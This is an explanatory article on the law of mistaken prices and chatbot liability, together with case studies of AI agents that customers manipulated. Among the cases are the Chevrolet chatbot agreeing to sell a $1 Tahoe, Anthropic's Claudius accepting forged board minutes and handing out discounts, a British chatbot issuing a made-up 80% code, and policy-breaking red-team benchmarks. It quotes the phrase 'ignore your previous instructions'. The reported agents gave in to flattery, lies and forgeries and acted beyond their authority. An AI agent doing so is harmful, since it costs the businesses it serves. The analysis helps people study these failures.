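The court declared the contracts void. The buyers had looked up the normal price, as a careful shopper would, but this helped to show that they knew about the mistake. Someone who bought one printer for their home without checking anything might have had a much better claim. Legally India similarly argues that online shops advertise so many extravagant discounts that they may struggle to prove a customer recognised a mistake.

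Unilateral mistake is also an awkward defence for a company with hundreds of buyers, because each buyer may have known something different. The judges considered the six buyers one at a time, looking at their jobs, web searches and messages. A right to reject orders before dispatch applies to every buyer, regardless of what each one knew.

### How much the buyer has to know

The trial judge in the printer case thought it enough that the buyers should have recognised the mistake, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract is void only if the buyer actually knew. This includes buyers who deliberately avoid finding out, which lawyers call "Nelsonian knowledge". Courts may infer knowledge from what any reasonable person would have realised, so the two standards can be hard to tell apart in practice.

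Buyers who merely should have known can still lose in Singapore, under a more flexible set of rules called equity, but only if they also behaved improperly. Suspecting a mistake and keeping quiet about it could be improper enough. Courts elsewhere draw the line in other places:

| Where | What the buyer knew | What happens to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, ordinary contract law | Knew of the mistake, or avoided finding out | It never existed |
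| Singapore, equity | Should have known, and behaved improperly | A court can set it aside |
| Canada | Knew or should have known, and enforcing the contract would be unfair | A court can set it aside |
| Many American states | Had reason to know, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable | The seller can cancel it |

The last column matters when the buyer has resold the goods. Suppose Digilandmall had delivered a printer and the buyer had sold it to a dentist who knew nothing about the mistake. If the first contract never existed, the buyer never owned the printer and the dentist may have to give it up. If a court instead sets the contract aside, it can take the dentist's interests into account.

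American law is unusual in sometimes releasing a seller even when the buyer had no idea about the mistake. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), a newspaper advertised a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The California Supreme Court held that the advertisement was an offer and that the customer had accepted it. A third off a used car is a believable discount, and the buyer had done nothing wrong. The court still released the dealer, because the mistake was honest and enforcing the sale would have been too harsh on a dealer who had paid $35,000 for the car. This rule is much more generous to sellers than the one in Hartog.

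### When both sides use software

The printer buyers left a record of what they were thinking when they placed their orders. But when one program trades with another, nobody is thinking about the contract as it forms. In 2020, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how the law of mistake should apply to such contracts.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main dealer on it. Its software made about 98% of the dealers' trades. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software to match, so it could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped posting new offers. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the old offers.

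The trading firm B2C2 also used software to post offers on the exchange. Its program calculated prices from other people's offers, so it needed a fallback price in case there were none. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had set the fallback at 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the shortage of offers made Quoine's system calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether on their behalf, starting with the lowest-priced offers and eventually reaching B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

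Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine had also warned customers, on a separate page about risks, that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but all five judges agreed that this warning was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake, and four of the five judges rejected that argument.

The majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known, at any point from writing the program until the trades took place, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept his fallback price. They also asked whether he was trying to profit from that. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm in unexpected conditions, and that he had thought such trades unlikely. He would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" to know about this mistake in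 advance.

The majority also doubted that the borrowers had made the kind of mistake that could release them from the contract. Both programs had set prices as their designers intended. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but that assumption was not a term of the contract, and neither was the racehorse trainer's belief about his oats.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had more or less answered this at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought B2C2 couldn't fairly keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as an error when it could return the money without hurting anyone.

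Mance's test seems easier to apply, because nobody has to work out what a programmer was thinking a year earlier. The majority's test may also reward programmers for not thinking hard about when an extreme price would be accepted, though the judges in the majority tried to prevent this by asking what the programmer should have known. Their best argument was that the traders had agreed to let software make contracts that nobody would review, and Mance's test would leave such a contract in doubt until a human looked at it. That review can come too late. In this case, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

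The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The test would be hard to apply to a language model, because the people who built the model can't usually predict what it will say to a particular customer. Asking what they had in mind would therefore rarely resolve a dispute.

### What airlines owe in the United States

For several years, American regulators did not let airlines plead mistake. In 2011 the Department of Transportation banned sellers of air travel from raising a price after the customer had paid in full. According to the department's 2015 notice, its enforcement office explained in 2012 that the ban covered mistaken fares. An airline had to honour a confirmed ticket even if the buyer had known the fare was wrong. The office also considered it unfair and deceptive for an airline to reserve a right to cancel mistaken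 tickets, so airlines couldn't use the kind of clause that had protected Holland America.

The duty applied to flights within, to or from the United States. It didn't help people who had bought the underpriced tickets for flights from Yangon, because the department decided it had no authority over trips between foreign airports.

On 8 May 2015, the department announced that it would stop enforcing the ban against airlines that cancelled mistaken fares, on two conditions. The airline has to prove that the fare was a mistake. It also has to refund the ticket and repay any reasonable expenses that customers incurred because they bought it, such as hotels they can't cancel, tours, visas and fees for cancelling connecting flights. The airline may ask for receipts. British Airways agreed to similar repayments in 2009, after it cancelled more than 1,200 bookings between the United States and India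 made at a mistaken fare of $40.

These conditions cover bargain hunters as well as honeymooners. Even a buyer who knew the fare was wrong can reclaim the cost of a hotel, so buying a mistaken fare risks less money than it seems to. The policy is still a good deal for the airline. If it cancels 1,000 tickets and one buyer in five has spent $300 on hotels, it would owe $60,000, far less than a planeload of business-class seats is worth. The airline owes more as buyers make more plans, so the policy also gives it a reason to cancel within days rather than wait two months, as Korean Air did.

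The policy was meant to last only until the department issued a final rule on mistaken fares. There is no sign that the department has done so, and the policy appears to be still in force in December 2026. The government's online edition of the federal regulations still included the ban in August 2026 (eCFR, *Prohibition on post-purchase price increase*), so the department could start enforcing it against mistaken fares again without writing a new rule.

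The U.S. Department of Transportation's July 2026 proposal, *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising*, makes the position slightly less certain. It concerns a separate rule requiring advertisements to show the full ticket price, but it would also withdraw nine guidance documents on fare advertising, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection*. The 2015 policy is about price increases after a purchase, so it is probably not one of the nine.

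### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that customers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights. Air Canada refused the claim, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

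British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled on the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

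Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given out false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It didn't decide that a chatbot can bind a company to a deal, though the case is often cited as proof of that. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

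A German appeals court has since taken a similar view in an advertising case. The chatbot of a cosmetic medicine business had falsely described its two doctors as specialists. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court in Hamm held the doctors responsible and allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. The law firm suggests that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell people, even if the companies took every precaution. This goes further than Moffatt, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless.

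A Chinese court reached the opposite result. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a man who used a chatbot to look up universities. The chatbot gave him the wrong location for a campus, insisted that the answer was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It also recommended that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court said that AI cannot express a legal intention, so the promise was not an offer from the company behind the chatbot.

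A shop's AI agent that quotes a price for a sofa it was set up to sell is in a different position from the service in the Hangzhou case. That case involved a general information service that warned its users about errors, and a promise unrelated to its business. If the court's reasoning did extend to the shop's agent, the shop would not be bound by anything the agent agreed to.

### Whether an AI agent can commit a company

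In the United States, companies would find it hard to argue that software can't make contracts for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows contracts to be formed through an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. A contract can form this way even if nobody at the company knew about it.

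Under the act, someone who accidentally orders 100 kettles instead of 10 can cancel if the website gave them no chance to correct the error, as long as they report it promptly and haven't used the kettles. A company whose software makes an error has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The United Nations has drafted similar rules for countries to adopt. Its trade law commission, UNCITRAL, approved the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) in July 2024 and intended it to cover AI as well as simpler programs (UN Information Service, 2024). The General Assembly endorsed it that December. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whoever uses an automated system is responsible for its actions and can't disown one merely because the result was unexpected. Article 8 broadly prevents the other side from relying on an action if they knew, or should have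 known, that the system's user did not expect it.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate this one into EU law or only issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

Such rules establish that an AI agent can make contracts for a company, but they don't settle how generous those contracts can be. For human staff, courts use the rule of apparent authority, which binds a business to a deal made by a representative if the business let that person appear entitled to make it. If a shop allows its assistants to give up to 10% off and one of them gives you 15%, the shop normally has to honour the discount, unless you knew about the limit or had good reason to suspect it.

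Software is not legally an agent in this sense, but *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, suggests that courts could reason by analogy. The more a company presents a chatbot as an official way to deal with the company, the more likely the chatbot is to bind it. Quinn, the BMW dealer's chatbot that seemed to be a member of staff, would be relatively likely to bind the dealer.

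### A discount won by persuasion

No court appears to have decided whether a company must honour a discount that a customer talked its AI agent into giving. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American ruling even on the simpler question in Moffatt, which was whether a company is liable for wrong information its chatbot gives a customer. Existing rules still give a fair idea of how the arguments would go.

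Suppose a shop sells a sofa for £1,000 and has privately instructed its AI agent never to go below £900. A customer truthfully mentions that a rival charges £850, and the agent matches the price. The shop will probably have to deliver the sofa, because haggling is legal, £850 is a believable price, and the customer had no way to know about the limit. A seller can usually undo a contract it made because of a lie, so the customer would be in a weaker position if the claim about the rival's price were false and the customer knew it.

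Suppose that a third customer tells no lies but argues with the agent for an hour and gets the sofa for £200. The shop would say that this customer must have known of the mistake, as the printer buyers did. The customer has a surprisingly good reply, at least under the approach of the Quoine majority. The agent was asked to sell for £200 and agreed to that price, without misplacing a decimal point. The shop's mistake was to assume that its agent would follow instructions, just as the borrowers had assumed that the exchange would keep working, and neither assumption is a term of the contract. The majority cited an English case in which a company was held to a settlement based on the wrong date, even though the other side had spotted the error and kept quiet.

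Mance's approach would suit the shop better, since any reasonable person who read the conversation would see that something had gone wrong. The Californian rule might also help if the shop had paid £600 for the sofa. But the shop's safest argument is probably apparent authority, because it doesn't depend on what kind of mistake the shop made. Few people would honestly believe that a sales assistant was entitled to take 80% off the price of a sofa.

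Much would depend on the transcript, which could be evidence of what the customer believed, as the printer buyers' messages were. If the agent said early on that £900 was its lowest price, the customer had some warning, though not a conclusive one, since human salespeople often say this and then go lower. A customer who typed "ignore your previous instructions", or pasted in a message from a forum thread about fooling the agent, would find it very hard to claim they thought the shop would approve.

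Some lawyers would put more of the risk on the company. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that businesses should honour their chatbots' promises because they choose and control the software, and customers can't tell which promises are authorised. California moved partly in this direction with a 2025 law. A company sued over harm from its AI system can't defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously, but it can still argue about what was foreseeable and whether the other side was partly at fault.

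Hinojosa's argument is persuasive for somebody like Moffatt, who asked a question and believed the answer. It is less persuasive for the case Hinojosa starts from, in which a customer reportedly spent an hour talking a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount and placed the order even after the website rejected the code. That customer had good reason to doubt that the discount was authorised.

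A shop should therefore win most disputes over absurd prices, if it can afford to fight them. It has much less chance of recovering small concessions. If 10,000 customers each talk the agent down to £850, the shop has given away £500,000 more than it meant to, but hardly any of those customers will have had reason to think they were getting more than an ordinary discount.

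## AI agents that customers talked into bad deals

In December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, found that its chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, would agree to almost anything. One man told it to accept whatever a customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not sell him the car.

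The Decoder describes how another visitor, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a restaurant visit and a weekend at a luxury resort. This is more worrying than the offer to sell a new car for $1, which no judge would expect of a dealer, because a 7% discount looks like an ordinary bargain.

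The Watsonville chatbot could only talk, so the dealer's staff could still refuse to sell the car. Since then, companies have given some agents control of prices, purchasing budgets and cryptocurrency wallets. Much of the public evidence on how such agents perform with real people comes from a few experiments and some embarrassing accidents.

### The shop that gave away a tungsten cube

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, restocked it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if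 its balance fell below zero. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published contains no rule about discounts.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

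Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a request for a discount isn't dangerous. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what customers asked. Claudius accepted criticism just as readily. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

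Some of the losses involved no pressure from customers. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and its largest fall in net worth came from buying a lot of cubes that it then sold for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sells online for $15. An agent that doesn't know what its goods cost also can't tell how much money it will lose by granting a customer a favour.

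### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic then replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in this second phase the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' websites, look up its past dealings with a customer, and collect payment before ordering anything. A human still had to approve its purchases.

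Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and said that it had to approve every financial decision and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour, so these results may not support having one agent supervise another. Seymour approved about eight of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently for every one it refused. It refused over 100, which implies more than 800 approvals.

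Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. A company that counted only discount codes would have recorded a great improvement even though it was still losing some of the money through refunds and store credits.

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, so an argument that worked on one was likely to work on the other. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and some of these chats ended in all-caps messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually dealt with this by writing firmer instructions.

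Anthropic attributes much of the shop's recovery to a change in procedure. Claudius used to name a low price and an optimistic delivery date as soon as somebody asked for a product. In the second phase, its instructions made it research both first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both were now realistic. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts, though another explanation is that employees had grown tired of asking for them. The model, the instructions, the tools, the supervisor and the customers' habits all changed over the same few months, so nobody can say how much of the 80% fall came from the newer model.

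Employees who had tired of discounts found other ways to trick Claudius. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, one employee claimed that an entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more confusion, it announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to reinstate Seymour.

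An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were enthusiastic. Under Seymour's terms, the engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions elsewhere. If they cost more than 65 cents a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. At $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. The agents treated this as a bulk order, but it was a bet on the price of onions. Seymour cancelled it only when another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

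Claudius also offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the fridge against thieves. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

### Forged minutes in the newsroom

Anthropic's staff were red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. In mid-November 2025 the company invited some outsiders to try. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) is by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the newspaper's machine and logged its deliveries.

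The first version ran on the old model, Sonnet 3.7. While only a few people could message it, it was strict, and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced that everything would be free for two hours. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing somebody's identity and demanded that it stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

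Claudius controlled the prices on the machine, so Long's 140 messages got free snacks for the whole newsroom. Few people would send that many messages for a free bag of crisps, but if an agent can change a price that everyone pays, one very persistent customer can cause losses on many sales.

Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The machine ended more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. A human had to approve purchases in this version, but human approval is weak protection when the approver has no reason to mind the loss. The approver here was Stern, who was writing an article about what the machine would do.

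The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour as its boss, and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. It ended the free promotion and for a while refused requests for lower prices. Long came back with a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose, which here included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales.

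Claudius spotted the forgery and told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated in an attempt at fraud. Seymour also responded sensibly at first, telling Claudius not to accept the minutes unless one of four named colleagues confirmed that the meeting had taken place. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

The agents had no good way to act on their suspicion. A human manager could have phoned the company's owners. Seymour instead proposed asking four people in a channel full of journalists who wanted free snacks. One of the four was a Rob, presumably the Rob who had invented the compliance rule. The $80 limit didn't stop the agents from giving stock away, because it applied only to buying it.

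Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, had filled up. Three weeks of chat with 70 journalists had added a lot of text to it. An ordinary customer-service agent starts afresh with each customer, so this should be less of a problem. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude it offers to the public. For both reasons, the experiment may make agents look easier to fool than they would be at an ordinary shop. But an ordinary shop has far more than 70 customers, and some of them would be trying to make money.

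Andon Labs tried again in 2026 with Vendo, an agent meant to buy supplies for a conference run by the magazine Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 editors and reporters immediately tried to break it. One used Claude to write a letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and claiming official approval for the request, but Vendo refused the request.

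This is weak evidence of progress since the newsroom coup. The journalists had been asking Vendo for things like guns and marijuana, and the letter seems to have supported a request of that kind. Even the first Claudius turned down sensitive orders, so a forged letter asking for 20% off the coffee would have been a better test. Vendo's main problem was keeping track of dozens of requests at once. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

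### A conversation about percentages

A small British firm had a more expensive encounter with a customer, if its owner's account is true. The only evidence is the owner's anonymous Reddit posts from February 2026. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, based its report on the first post, and Hinojosa's law journal article arguing for holding businesses to their chatbots' promises cites the same post.

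The owner said the chatbot was there to answer questions from 6pm to 9am and had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour chatting with it. The customer got it to show how good it was at maths, moved on to percentages, and asked about discounts on a theoretical order. After the customer complimented it, the chatbot produced a code for 25% off, and later raised the discount to 80%. The customer placed an order of more than £8,000 and threatened to sue when the owner wrote to cancel it.

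The firm would not have forbidden any of the customer's early requests. A chatbot can reasonably work out 25% of £400, and a made-up example about the firm's own products is only a little different. Each answer made the next request look normal. A filter that checked each message separately for signs of an attack might have found nothing wrong until the chatbot issued the code.

The owner called the code completely fake, so the chatbot had apparently made it up. The owner had moved to cancel the order, so the firm would lose the value of the discount only if it backed down or lost in court. It is unclear whether £8,000 was the price before or after the discount. The discount was worth £6,400 in the first case and £32,000 in the second. The owner spoke of losing thousands of pounds, which fits the smaller figure better. The outcome of the dispute is not public.

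### Quinn's two mistakes

In June 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered C$27,162.79 for a used car after confusing the customer's loan balance with the dealer's price. Nobody had tried to trick it. The customer, Zach Giacomelli, had taken the car to the dealership, found that it needed expensive repairs and asked whether the dealer would buy it back. The sales manager traced the confusion to a human employee's miscommunication, according to Edelstein (2026), *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*.

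This resembles Bithumb's payout of 620,000 bitcoin instead of 620,000 won. In both cases the number was right, but the software treated it as a measure of the wrong thing. The offer's precision was also a clue to the error, since car dealers don't usually value old cars to the nearest cent.

Quinn then made a second mistake. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that when Giacomelli asked for C$28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in that afternoon to lock in the deal. The first mistake doesn't explain this, because if Quinn had treated C$27,162.79 as the dealer's price, it should not have agreed so readily to pay more. Quinn apparently had neither a valuation of the car nor a spending limit.

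An Autopian reader noticed that, in a published screenshot, Quinn wrote that it would have the team review the car for a value. If so, Giacomelli had good reason to think a person had approved the offer. The dealer eventually honoured the first figure but not the C$28,000.

### Lobstar Wilde's missing memory

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it and an account on X. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. Lobstar Wilde began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and giving them, along with an insult, to people who begged it for money.

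One of these people said that a lobster had given his uncle tetanus and that he needed 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, for the treatment, or about $320. The agent sent him every token it had, worth up to $450,000 on paper. In the blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) describes first suspecting that somebody had hacked or tricked the agent, then concluding that it had lost part of its memory.

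Lobstar Wilde ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model tools and somewhere to keep notes. OpenClaw gave the model the current conversation and, at the start of each session, some files, including one about the agent's personality. When a conversation grew too long, OpenClaw normally prompted the agent to write down anything important and then summarise the older messages.

That never happened here, because the session broke before it grew too long. A tool name in it exceeded a 200-character limit, so the model provider rejected every request, including the one needed to summarise the conversation. Pash had to start a new session. The files survived, but the agent had never recorded in them that it already owned 52 million tokens.

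Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It learned that it had a habit of buying tokens and giving them to beggars, but not how many tokens it already had. When the man with the uncle appeared, it bought about $300 worth, checked its balance afterwards, saw some 52 million tokens, and assumed it had just bought them all. If it had also checked its balance before the purchase, it could have subtracted to find how many it had bought. It could also have noticed that $300 was far too little to buy $450,000 worth of tokens.

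The size of the loss depends on when and how you value the tokens. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, puts them at about $250,000, and the agent posted that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, mentions a transfer record showing $441,788. But the recipient got only about $40,000. As SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* explains, he sold everything within about 15 minutes, and there were probably too few buyers for so many tokens at the going price. Pash would have had the same problem if he had sold in a hurry, and he had paid nothing for the tokens, so $40,000 seems a fairer estimate of the loss than $450,000.

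Some people on X thought the gift was a publicity stunt. The token's price rose by 32% in a day, and Pash writes that the agent's wallet, which collected a fee on every trade, ended up with more than $300,000. One sceptic pointed out that the recipient had moved his money to a wallet that already held $50,000. None of this proves the gift was staged, since a real mistake would have attracted traders too. Pash's explanation is detailed and plausible, but he ran the system and gained from the attention, so an independent account of the logs would be better. Even if he staged the gift, an agent could easily lose track of a balance in the way he describes.

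### When both sides send an agent

In all of these cases the AI agent was dealing with a human. In December 2025 Anthropic tested AI agents that bargained with each other. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 Anthropic employees traded their own belongings through Claude. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, who later met to swap the goods.

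The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Most people were satisfied, though, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic had secretly run the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Anthropic could then compare the prices the same item sold for when different models bargained over it.

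| Result | Difference with the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Owner's rating of fairness, from 1 to 7 | Almost none (4.05 against 4.06) |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained about 13% as a seller and 12% as a buyer. If the models had been equal, price gaps this large would arise by chance at most about 3% of the time. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the gap may be somewhat overstated if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

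Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more, and people didn't notice it. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

These losses are worrying for a company because they look ordinary. A shop that earned 10% on each sale and gave up 13% to customers with better agents would lose money on deals its own staff considered fair. This assumes the result for second-hand bikes also holds for shops, which it may not. Used goods have no clear market price, which leaves a lot of room for haggling, and a shop can refuse to haggle.

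Project Deal provides little evidence about how agents handle hostile customers, because it wasn't designed to test whether they could resist forged documents or an hour of persuasion. The participants were colleagues, some of whom had asked their agents to be nice, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Haiku got worse prices than Opus, but that doesn't show that Opus is hard to deceive. The newsroom's second machine accepted the forged minutes while running on Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the one it replaced.

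### Why the agents made bad deals

Most of these incidents had more than one cause, but it helps to separate them, because they call for different remedies.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The customer argues, flatters or keeps asking | The office shop's discounts, the British firm's 80% |
| False evidence | The customer lies about a fact or forges a document | The Chevrolet "manager", the newsroom's board minutes |
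| Forgotten context | The agent loses a fact or decision that it once had | The discount codes that came back, Lobstar Wilde |
| Arithmetic or unit errors | The agent misreads a number or fails to check it | Metal cubes sold below cost, Quinn's first offer |
| Missing authority checks | Nothing outside the conversation confirms who may agree to what | The $10-an-hour guard, Quinn's reply to C$28,000 |

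Persuasion and false evidence can be hard to tell apart. Long's claim that Claudius was a Soviet vending machine was false, but it was closer to a game than to a lie, and she needed 140 messages to make it work. Barry's invented rule was a plain lie, and Claudius gave in much faster. Dishonest customers can reuse either kind of trick, but they can't make an agent's session crash at a convenient moment, so benefiting from forgotten context is mainly a matter of luck.

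Newer models seem to have improved most at resisting persuasion. In the newsroom, people began emptying the first machine just by talking to it, but Long used forged documents to defeat the second. If that pattern holds elsewhere, customers who only haggle will get less, and more of those who succeed will be people willing to lie, which would give the company a stronger legal case against them.

Agents have made some progress in handling false evidence, since Sonnet 4.5 recognised the minutes as a probable forgery and Vendo rejected the hotel letter. But recognising the forgery did not protect the newsroom's machine, and agents will not always spot one. If a letter looks right and supports a modest request, it may be impossible for any model to tell from the text alone whether it is genuine.

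The evidence on memory is less encouraging. In 2026, Vendo was losing track of orders while serving only about 25 people. Newer models can take in more text at once, which should help in long conversations, but it wouldn't have fixed Lobstar Wilde's problem, because the software around the model didn't show it the balance.

The agents went wrong because they used a figure that meant something else or never looked for the figure they needed. They rarely got the arithmetic wrong, and the British chatbot's customer complimented it on its skill with percentages. The office shop began using the right figures more often partly because Anthropic put the cost of each item where Claudius could see it, which would have helped a weaker model too. Quinn made its error as late as June 2026, although a dealer's chatbot may well use an old or cheap model.

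A better model does little about missing authority checks. Seymour could not confirm a board meeting because nobody had given it a reliable list of board members or a way to reach them. Quinn needed to be given the dealer's highest price, along with software that blocked any higher offer.

These incidents are better evidence of how agents can fail than of how often they do. They became public because they were funny, because a company had set them up to be studied, or because an owner or a customer complained. A customer who talks an agent into an extra 10% off has no reason to tell anyone. The record is also out of date. The newest model named in these accounts as facing hostile customers is Sonnet 4.5, which was over a year old by December 2026.

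## What tests of customer-facing agents have found

Researchers measure how often agents give in by running hundreds of conversations in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the company's agent. The agent usually gets a written policy, an invented customer database and tools for tasks such as cancelling a booking. The researchers then compare what the agent did with what the policy allowed. Nobody loses money, so they can try the same trick many times on several models.

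### Customers who know the rules

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, created τ-break, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which customers ask for things the policy forbids. They adapted it from τ-bench, which measures how well agents serve ordinary airline and retail customers. For the airline tasks, they ran an agent with no policy, which did whatever customers asked, and looked for actions that the real policy would have prevented. This produced 20 tasks, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. For the retail tasks, they added a rule that the agent must check a customer's identity before making sensitive changes, and turned 30 requests into attempts to get round it.

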